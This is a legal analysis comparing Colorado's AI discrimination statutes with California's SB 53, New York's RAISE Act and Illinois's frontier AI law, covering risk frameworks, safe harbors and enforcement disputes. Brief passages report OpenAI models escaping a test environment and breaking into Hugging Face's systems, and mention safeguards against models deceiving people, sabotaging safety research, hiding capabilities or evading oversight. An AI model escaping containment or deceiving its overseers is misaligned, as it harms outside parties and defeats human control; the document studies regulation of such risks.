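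There are also two practical reasons to place the duties on developers. Colorado's split assumes that the deployer is a business that wants to obey the law, but a customer planning a cyberattack would not write an honest impact assessment. Frontier developers are also few and their customers many, so a small state office can monitor the developers much more easily. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on the developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

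Internal risk means that a law must apply to developers from the start of training, but it is no reason to exempt the businesses that use the model later. The laws also leave a gap in covering this risk, because only deployment triggers the transparency report. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore publishes no report on it. If its revenue is also below $500 million, it need not publish a framework or send internal-use summaries, although it must still report critical safety incidents.

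### Companies that modify a model

The main objection is that the frontier laws don't cover companies that change a model or build on it. One company might fine-tune a model (train it further on its own data) so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons. Another might build an agent, software that lets the model run code, send messages and spend money by itself. Either could make a model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it.

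The RAISE Act's rule for counting computing power may provide an answer, because it adds later fine-tuning to the original training run (§ 1420(9)(b)). At first sight, the rule seems to cover anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, since the total is already above 10^26 operations before they start.

The definition of a frontier developer in § 1420(8) suggests the opposite. It depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", so another company's operations probably don't count. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^23 to fine-tune it. The start-up's own operations are a thousandth of the threshold, so it would not be a frontier developer in New York even if it had removed every safeguard.

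A frontier model can have no frontier developer if two companies share the training and neither reaches the threshold alone. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another applies 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to be a frontier model, but neither company used enough to be a frontier developer. The law would have covered a single company that did both stages. The counting rule therefore stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into stages, but it does little about modification by others.

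Illinois may differ because its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without New York's words about what that person used. Under this text, the company that did the second stage of training has a weaker defense, and perhaps the start-up does too. A court might still hesitate to treat every business that fine-tunes a large model as a frontier developer, since that would extend the law far beyond the few companies it seems meant for.

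The counting rule does not address agents, because a company can build an agent without any training. When a customer builds an agent, the customer decides whether a person approves each step, and that decision can determine whether an attack by the agent counts toward catastrophic risk. The developer's duties therefore depend partly on a choice made by a company that has no duties itself.

The developer does carry some of this risk. "Deploy" includes making a model available for modification or for combination with other software, so a serious assessment before release should cover what customers might foreseeably do with it. A company that sells access through an API can also watch for misuse and cut a customer off. A company that publishes the weights has no such control over how they are used, so the objection is strongest for open-weight models.

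Colorado's acts contain an alternative to the computing threshold. The 2024 Act made a company a developer if its deliberate change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, however little computing the change took. A frontier law could do the same for changes that create a new catastrophic risk, and the start-up that removed the safeguards would then have duties. This would create uncertainty, because thousands of small companies would have to judge whether their changes made a pandemic or a major cyberattack more likely, and few have the expertise. Under the computing threshold, companies know in advance whether they have duties, but they can remove a model's safeguards without even notifying the state.

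## Required risk-management programs

A risk-management program is a company's standing plan for finding and reducing a particular kind of harm. The 2024 Colorado Act required one from businesses that used high-risk AI systems, and the frontier laws require one from the largest companies that train frontier models. Colorado's attorney general could have challenged a program as unreasonable. Under the frontier laws, each company decides what to commit to in its program, and the state can only enforce those commitments.

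### Colorado's program and duty of care

Section 6-1-1703 of the Colorado General Assembly's 2024 act gave deployers three connected duties, the broadest of which was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, under which a court considers what a careful business would have done in the same position.

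Subsection (2) required a risk-management policy and program. It had to set out the principles, processes and staff that the deployer used to identify, document and reduce discrimination risks, and the deployer had to keep it up to date for as long as it used the system. The program also had to be reasonable in light of four things:

- the guidance in the NIST AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), in an equivalent recognized framework or in one that the attorney general chose;
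- the deployer's size and complexity;
- the nature and scope of its high-risk systems, including their intended uses;
- the sensitivity and volume of the data it processed.

Suppose the online lender from the earlier example has 60 employees and one credit-scoring tool, while a national bank runs 40 tools on millions of customers. One employee who compares approval rates every quarter might be a reasonable program for the lender but not for the bank. The act did not specify how much each company had to do, although the attorney general could write rules on what programs had to contain (§ 6-1-1707(1)(c)).

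Subsection (3) required deployers to complete an impact assessment at least yearly and within 90 days after a substantial modification. Each assessment was a written analysis of one system or a group of comparable systems. The lender would have described the tool's purpose, the types of data it used, how the lender measured its performance, any risk that it disfavored recent immigrants, and how the lender had addressed that risk and monitored the results. The lender would have had to keep these records for three years after it last used the tool.

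The lender also had to check each year that the tool was not causing discrimination. As the earlier example showed, raising the cutoff can widen the gap in approval rates with no change to the software. A yearly check of actual decisions could catch this, but a test of the software before purchase would miss it.

The duty of care applied to what the lender did with its findings. If the lender's assessment revealed the gap and it did nothing, it could have failed to use reasonable care even with complete files. The exemption in subsection (6) let qualifying small deployers skip the program and the assessment, but they still had the duty of care.

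### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
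3. applying mitigations based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
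10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

Topics 2 to 4 form the core of the framework. A company might set its threshold at the point where a model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen, then test each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds the safeguards in its framework, such as filters on the model's answers or stricter limits on access, and checks that they are adequate before release. The law requires the company to describe these steps but lets it choose the threshold, the test and the safeguards.

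The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's rewritten RAISE Act lists the same ten topics in § 1421 as California's law and has the same rules on reviews and changes. Its wording is slightly stricter, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the company "approaches" it. A one-sentence description of how a company deals with biological risk might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

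### How the two requirements differ

| | Colorado's 2024 program | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The deployer, for the systems it uses | The large frontier developer, for the models it trains |
| Who reads it | The deployer's staff, and the attorney general on request | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| What standard it must meet | Reasonable in light of the four criteria | Covers ten topics, with content the company chooses |
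| What counts as a breach | No program, or an unreasonable one | No framework, an incomplete one, or failure to follow it |

Both laws require a written program that the company reviews regularly, and both refer to outside standards. But they place the duty on different parties and give the state different grounds for suing.

A smaller duty that Colorado placed on developers is closer to a frontier framework. Under § 6-1-1702(4), a developer had to publish a statement summarizing how it managed discrimination risks, and update it whenever it became inaccurate. Like a frontier framework, the statement was a developer's public account of its own practices. But it was only a summary, and the developer's main duty was still reasonable care, whatever it promised in the statement.

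Who can read a program affects how the state learns of problems. Colorado's attorney general could require a deployer to hand over its program and impact assessments within 90 days, but the state's open-records law did not cover those documents. The public saw only a summary on the deployer's website. Applicants and journalists could not compare the program with the deployer's conduct, so the attorney general would have had to suspect a problem before requesting the documents.

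A frontier framework is public, so outsiders can check whether the company keeps its commitments. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Section 22757.12 does not require it to send that text to the state. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

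The most important difference is the legal standard, which determines whether the state can challenge the quality of a company's program. In Colorado, the attorney general could have argued that a lender's program was unreasonable because nobody compared approval rates by national origin. California's attorney general cannot make the same argument about a frontier framework that sets its capability thresholds too high, as long as the framework covers thresholds and the company follows it.

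### Enforceable promises and misleading statements

The frontier laws make companies' voluntary promises legally binding. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy faced criticism and perhaps a claim under general consumer-protection law. Now a large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework violates SB 53 even if nobody is hurt. New York's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

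A second rule, § 22757.12(e), prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule covers statements outside official documents. For example, if a chief executive falsely said in an interview that outside biologists had tested a model, the statement could violate the law.

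The rule does not apply to a statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly reports a careful test therefore does not break the rule if the test later turns out to have missed something. The exception covers only statements, so a company that misreads its own framework in good faith and skips a required safeguard has still failed to comply with the framework. Because the penalty depends on severity, an honest mistake could reduce it.

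Neither rule sets a minimum level of safety. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could state that it does not use third-party assessors, as long as this was true.

A law that holds AI companies to their own safety promises gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. For example, one company might promise that outside experts will test every new model for help with pathogens and that it will not release a model that fails, while another promises to "consider biological risks where appropriate". If both release models without any outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although its model may be just as dangerous. New York's "in detail" requirement reduces this problem, because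 a framework as vague as the second company's might not comply.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies may get ahead.

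KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing its pledge, which may never have been binding under the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state can enforce a promise only if the company puts it in the framework the law requires, so a company can keep its most ambitious commitments in another document and change them without giving the state a reason.

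Second, the law would have allowed the change even if the pledge had been in the framework. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no test for a good justification, so "our competitors have not paused" would probably be enough. A false reason could violate the ban on misleading statements, but an honest one would not, even if critics found it unpersuasive.

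The 30-day rule may also let a company drop a commitment before it publishes the change. Suppose a framework promises a month of outside testing before each release. The company deletes the promise on March 1, releases a model without that testing on March 3 and publishes the new framework on March 30. It could argue that it followed the framework in force on March 3. The attorney general could answer that the company had to comply with the version it had published, and that leaving the old promise on its website misled the public. The statute does not settle the question. The transparency report due at release would at least show how much third-party evaluators were involved.

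The framework duty gives the state some protection against a company that quietly breaks a promise, but very little against one that openly withdraws it. This still improves on purely voluntary policies, because the public learns of the change and can read the reason for it. But the law does nothing to keep a pledge to pause in place when a company is under pressure to drop it, which is when the pledge matters most.

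### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk. OpenAI presented the classification as a precaution in the model's system card, the report released with it.

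The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. The group argued that the framework requires special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had placed a model in that category but apparently released it without those safeguards.

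OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

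The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because one of its earlier, less advanced models already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

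California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, saying only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety. The allegation remains unproven. OpenAI did not claim to have applied the disputed safeguards, so the case depends on whether the framework required them.

SB 53 sets no rule for how a court should interpret an ambiguous framework. In contract law, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and a court might do the same here. If it instead accepted the company's later explanation, companies would benefit from writing unclear frameworks. OpenAI's clarification is also weak evidence of what the framework meant beforehand, because it came in a document about the model in dispute.

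The other problem is that a promise is hard to enforce if it takes effect only when the company's own experts find a certain capability, because the state would have no agreed test for showing that they were wrong. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests, which measure related abilities. It took the cautious approach on cybersecurity and assumed that the model might have reached the threshold, but on autonomy it used the proxies and expert judgment to conclude that the model had not.

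California opened a different investigation of OpenAI later in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The announcement mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

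According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but the law separately requires the company to follow its own framework. If that framework promised particular controls on internal testing and OpenAI did not apply them, the attorney general could sue. This is uncertain, because The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules.

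### Weak frameworks and missing standards

Critics argue that a company can comply with the frontier laws by writing a weak framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires a company, at minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the law's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry. SB 1047's duty of care would have set a minimum standard, but SB 53 left it out.

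Legislators, however, had no agreed technical standard to impose. OpenAI has had difficulty measuring autonomy, and if a leading developer cannot test definitively for a capability, a legislature is unlikely to be able to write a reliable test into a statute. Even a test that is adequate today could be useless for next year's models, and the company would still have to pay for it.

Discrimination law has an advantage because people can count the outcomes it covers. Federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In the earlier lending example, a cutoff of 600 passes this test because the two groups' rates are 70 and 80 percent, a ratio of 0.875. A cutoff of 700 fails because the rates are 25 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.5. No similar count exists for the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and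 regulators cannot wait for enough cases to produce one.

This is a good reason not to put a numerical limit on dangerous capabilities in a statute, but it does not justify having no minimum at all. Colorado's act had no numerical limit either. It required a reasonable program, and a court could apply that standard to the worst cases without settling the hard ones. A framework that did not provide for testing whether a model could help with biological weapons would be unreasonable on almost any view. The drawbacks of such a standard are that a few state lawyers would be judging technical choices that experts dispute, and companies could not be sure in advance whether they had complied. But only a few large companies would face that uncertainty, and they can afford advice.

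Legislators could also close some gaps without setting technical standards. They could provide that a weakened framework does not apply to a new model until the company has published it. They could require a company to state its thresholds specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed them. New York's oversight office may be able to do some of this by rule, for example by defining "in detail", because § 1429 of the RAISE Act authorizes it to adopt implementing regulations. A rule setting a maximum level of risk would be much harder to defend, since the act requires a company only to describe its approach and follow it.

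OpenAI has asked for more than SB 53 requires. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the company wanted California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. OpenAI has reasons to prefer rules that also bind its competitors, and a national law could spare it from separate state laws. Still, the request weakens the claim that no useful minimum is possible, because developers can monitor for incidents without a precise measure of danger.

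The 2026 Colorado Act dropped the duty to have a risk-management program before the attorney general could apply it to anyone, so Colorado provides no evidence on whether a reasonableness standard would work. The act also dropped impact assessments and the duty of care. From January 1, 2027, only the frontier laws among the four statutes will require a risk-management program.

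## Safe harbors and the NIST framework

Under the 2024 Colorado Act's safe harbors, companies that followed recognized AI risk frameworks gained legal advantages, including a defense against a suit by the attorney general. The frontier laws require large developers to describe how they use such standards but give them no protection in return. They do contain an equivalence clause, similar to a safe harbor but narrower, under which meeting a federal rule can count as meeting the state's.

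### The two frameworks

The 2024 Colorado Act named two frameworks. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The online lender from the earlier examples would put someone in charge of its credit-scoring tool (govern), identify whom the tool might harm (map), compare approval rates by national origin (measure) and change the cutoff if the gap was too wide (manage).

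ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, such as staff roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, but NIST offers no certificate for the AI RMF.

Neither document sets a maximum acceptable gap for the lender. NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. A company can therefore follow either document carefully and still discriminate, so a state that grants protection for following them rewards good procedure regardless of the outcome.

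### Three legal effects in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act made risk management frameworks such as NIST's one of four criteria for judging whether a deployer's risk program was reasonable (§ 6-1-1703(2)(a)). A lender did not have to follow any framework in full, but a program that never compared approval rates across groups would have looked weak against NIST's guidance on measurement.

The act also created a rebuttable presumption, in suits by the attorney general, that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with its own section of the act and with the attorney general's rules (§§ 6-1-1702(1) and 6-1-1703(1)). These provisions did not mention NIST, but the frameworks mattered indirectly because a deployer normally needed a reasonable risk program to comply with its section. A developer did not need such a program and could qualify for the presumption by supplying its documents,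 publishing its statement and reporting discrimination. A small deployer covered by the paperwork exemption could qualify with little more than notices to consumers and reports to the state.

The presumption had a drafting flaw. Each section included the duty of reasonable care, so read literally, the law required a company to show that it had been careful before the court would presume it had been. A court would probably have read the condition as covering only the section's other duties. Even then the benefit was modest, because the attorney general would normally have had to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption mainly meant that a bad outcome and a general complaint would not be enough to prove it.

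A company could use the affirmative defense in § 6-1-1706(3) to avoid liability even after the attorney general had shown a violation. It had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework.

| | Measure of reasonableness | Presumption | Affirmative defense |
|---|---|---|---|
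| What the company had to do | Run a program that was reasonable in light of NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Comply with its section of the act and any rules | Find and cure the violation, and comply with NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent |
| What it gained | It met the program requirement | The court assumed reasonable care unless the attorney general disproved it | No liability for that violation |

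The defense was worded more strictly than the program requirement. A program could draw on the NIST AI RMF "or" ISO/IEC 42001, but the defense required compliance with one "and" the other, unless the company used another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. It is also unclear what complying with the AI RMF would mean, since NIST wrote it as a set of suggestions. The attorney general could have clarified this by rule under § 6-1-1707(1)(f).

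Both provisions referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so a federal agency could influence a state civil rights statute by revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST had done so while the act was in force, a company could have qualified for Colorado's defense by following guidance less focused on the discrimination Colorado was regulating.

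Under § 6-1-1706(5), the presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued under the act, so neither would have affected a refused applicant's suit under existing discrimination law.

### Ohio's defense and the Texas version

Ohio had used the same idea in its 2018 cybersecurity safe harbor, now chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code. Suppose hackers steal customer records from a retailer, and the customers sue it for failing to protect them. The retailer has an affirmative defense to their tort claims if it kept and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Ohio offered the defense as an incentive and did not require any company to adopt such a program.

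Colorado's drafters drew on the same body of law. Ohio scales a company's required program to the company's "size and complexity", the "nature and scope" of its activities and the sensitivity of its information. Colorado scaled its programs to nearly the same three factors in the same order. Both lists resemble the Federal Trade Commission's older data security rule for financial companies, so it is more likely that both states drew on a common source than that Colorado copied Ohio directly.

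Ohio's defense, however, applies when injured people sue in tort, while Colorado's applied only against the state. Ohio also gives a company a year to adapt when a framework changes, and Colorado's act did not.

Texas's HB 149 has a defense (Business & Commerce Code § 552.105) closer to Colorado's. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or state agency guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The profile is a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and similar content, so it is an odd choice for a credit-scoring tool. A lender could use the AI RMF itself.

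Colorado's safe harbor required companies to follow a framework however they discovered a violation, whereas Texas's requires it for only one method of discovery. A Texas company that found a violation by red-teaming would not need to follow the NIST framework.

### Standards in the frontier laws

The frontier laws also refer to outside standards, but only as a topic that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. Under § 22757.12(a)(1) of California's SB 53, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The RAISE Act (§ 1421(1)(a)) and the Illinois Act (§ 10(a)(1)) include the same requirement. None of these provisions names a particular standard or requires a company to adopt one.

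Adopting a standard gives a developer no presumption or defense, and may increase its legal exposure. If the developer promises in its framework to follow a voluntary NIST document on testing models for dangerous capabilities, that promise becomes enforceable, and skipping one of the tests could cost it up to $1 million in California.

Colorado's law encouraged companies to adopt a recognized framework and follow it closely, while the frontier laws encourage them to mention standards in general terms. This is a weakness, because a common standard would make it easier for outsiders to compare companies and for the state to judge their frameworks. A law could reduce the problem by requiring developers to identify each standard they follow and explain any departures, without granting them immunity for doing so.

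### When a federal rule counts as compliance

Under § 6-1-1705(5)(a), Colorado's act exempted a high-risk system that met a federal agency's standards, if those standards were substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. It also exempted a system that an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, without requiring equivalence. A diagnostic tool could therefore be exempt even if the agency had never checked it for discrimination.

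The frontier laws also contain an equivalence clause, with a different procedure. Under § 1422(8)–(10) of New York's RAISE Act, the state's oversight office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer that wants to rely on it must declare this to the office, and then counts as complying with New York's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that makes the declaration and then fails to meet the standard violates the RAISE Act.

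Suppose the federal government requires reports within 48 hours, and a developer has told New York that it will rely on that rule. The developer learns of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and reports it at noon on Wednesday, 51 hours later. The report would have met New York's own 72-hour deadline, but the developer has violated the RAISE Act because it missed the federal one. In Colorado, a company that fell short of the federal standard would have lost its exemption, but the state would still have had to show that the company violated the state act.

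SB 53 has nearly the same clause at § 22757.13(h)–(j), but New York added a requirement that a developer using the federal route send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time. California's clause does not require copies, and the federal rule need not require reports to California either, so the state could hear nothing directly about an incident and the incident could be missing from its annual public summary. New York's version is better, since sending one extra copy takes the developer very little effort.

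Section 17 of the Illinois act is much wider, because a developer that meets the designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act. The federal standard must also meet more conditions. It must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require equivalent independent audits.

| | 2024 Colorado Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
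| What a federal rule could replace | The whole act | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Who decides whether it is equivalent | The company claims it and must prove it | State agency, in advance | State agency, in advance | State agency, in advance |
| Effect of missing the federal standard | The state act applies | Violation of the state act | Violation of the state act | Violation of the state act |
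| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | No | Yes | No |

It isn't clear what happens in Illinois while no federal rule qualifies. Under Section 17, the agency "shall" designate one or more federal documents, but it cannot designate a document that doesn't exist. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty as designating "any" that qualify, which is the sensible reading. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. Wilson Sonsini (2026) argued that the act, mainly because of its audits, is more burdensome than what the Trump administration seems to want from states. A federal rule with an equivalent audit requirement therefore seems unlikely soon.

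The equivalence clause passes the textual test in outline, since both kinds of law excuse a company that meets an equivalent federal standard. The drafting record contains no evidence that the frontier clause came from Colorado. The frontier version works better in one respect, because a developer knows whether the state accepts a federal rule before relying on it. A Colorado company might have learned only in court that its federal standard was not equivalent.

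### Is there anything to shield developers from?

The frontier laws may lack a safe harbor because they do not contain a duty of care. Colorado's presumption concerned whether a company had been careful enough. Under SB 53, the attorney general asks whether a company published its framework, followed it and reported an incident, so a presumption of care would be irrelevant. The 2026 Colorado Act is consistent with this explanation, since the legislature dropped the duty of care and the affirmative defense together.

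The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed in 2024 required developers to take reasonable care but had no safe harbor. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it, but under the bill these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". So even with a duty of care, the drafters did not want a good protocol to be enough to prove that a developer had taken reasonable care.

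The explanation is also incomplete because ordinary tort law still applies. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, victims can still sue the developer for negligence. Section 5(c) of SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact, as do the New York and Illinois laws. Ohio created a defense to ordinary tort claims without creating a new duty, so a frontier law could have done the same.

Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms". Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). It defined critical harms as events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would have qualified for the shield if it had published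 a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The developer would have written the protocol itself, and no one would have had to judge whether it was adequate. A company that ran weak tests and carelessly missed a danger could have kept its protection if it had promised only weak tests. Oddly, the threshold would also have let victims' families sue if a negligent developer's model helped an attacker kill 90 people, but shielded the developer if the model helped kill 200.

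A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute such access, so the second option might have required little new work from them.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic objected that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the protection, because the bill did not cover reckless developers. But recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness, particularly when the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois Act, which has no liability shield.

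The lack of a duty of care explains why the frontier laws have no presumption like Colorado's, but not why they have no defense like Ohio's. A better explanation for the missing defense is that legislators wanted negligence law to keep working. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The statute does not enforce due care, so the prospect of a lawsuit is one of the few legal reasons for developers to take more care than their own frameworks require.

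### No settled standard for catastrophic risk

The other explanation is that legislators had no suitable standard on which to base a safe harbor. When Ohio enacted its safe harbor, companies could choose among several established security frameworks, some with detailed lists of controls. Developers have no comparable standard for what precautions are enough for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

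NIST's framework advises that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the company can manage them. That is stricter than anything in SB 53, but NIST does not explain how a company should decide that a catastrophic risk is present. The Generative AI Profile covers twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each, but it does not set limits either.

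NIST's more specific work has come out largely as drafts. In January 2025 it published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which covers threat assessment, protection against model theft, testing and monitoring, but leaves developers to decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing advanced models, published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models (NIST AI 800-2). It covers how to run the tests and report them properly, but doesn't set results that a model must achieve before release.

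A safe harbor built on these documents would therefore protect a developer for following a process, as Colorado's did, even though a mistake in this field could kill thousands of people. If a bad process leads to discrimination, a court can still order changes and compensation, but after a pandemic, compensation would be inadequate and the developer might be bankrupt. This is a good reason to withhold immunity until standards exist that reliably reduce the danger.

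The lack of a settled standard cannot be a complete explanation, though, because SB 3444 avoided the problem by using each company's own protocol as the standard. Without a settled standard, a safe harbor serves the public poorly, but a legislature can still offer one.

### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in February 2025, initially proposed another solution, letting private experts set the standards. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a version in which the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. They would develop safety standards and certify AI models and applications. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* adds that certification would give developers a legal presumption in civil suits, which might protect them from liability.

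SB 813 covered AI generally, not only frontier models. If a certified medical system had given a patient wrong advice and the patient had sued, the court would have started from a presumption in the developer's favor, which the patient would have had to overcome. Colorado's presumption applied only against the attorney general, so it gave developers no protection in private suits.

The argument for the presumption is that it gives companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny that the law does not require. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, described the proposal as combining "legal risk mitigation" with "business incentive alignment". But companies would choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier could attract business by being lenient. The injured person would then bear the cost of a bad certificate that he had no part in choosing.

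The bill seems to have lost the presumption by January 2026. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations" to certify models and applications. Its summary of the bill lists no legal presumption, although a fiscal note in the same document still includes a warning that a presumption could make court cases more complex. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are usually on opposite sides of liability disputes. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", which is a fair criticism because certification no longer carried a legal benefit.

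The proposal kept changing. One version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have placed the commission in a different agency and required it to write two sets of standards, one for determining whether a system met California law and the other for whether it substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

Governor Newsom signed a much smaller bill on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which creates no commission and no certificate for models. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations. Under Government Code § 8898.4, no company has to hire one, and the chapter creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

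The only legal protection left is one sentence in § 8898.4(b). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the chapter is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can therefore see a clean audit and still find the developer negligent. SB 1047 used similar wording for safety protocols.

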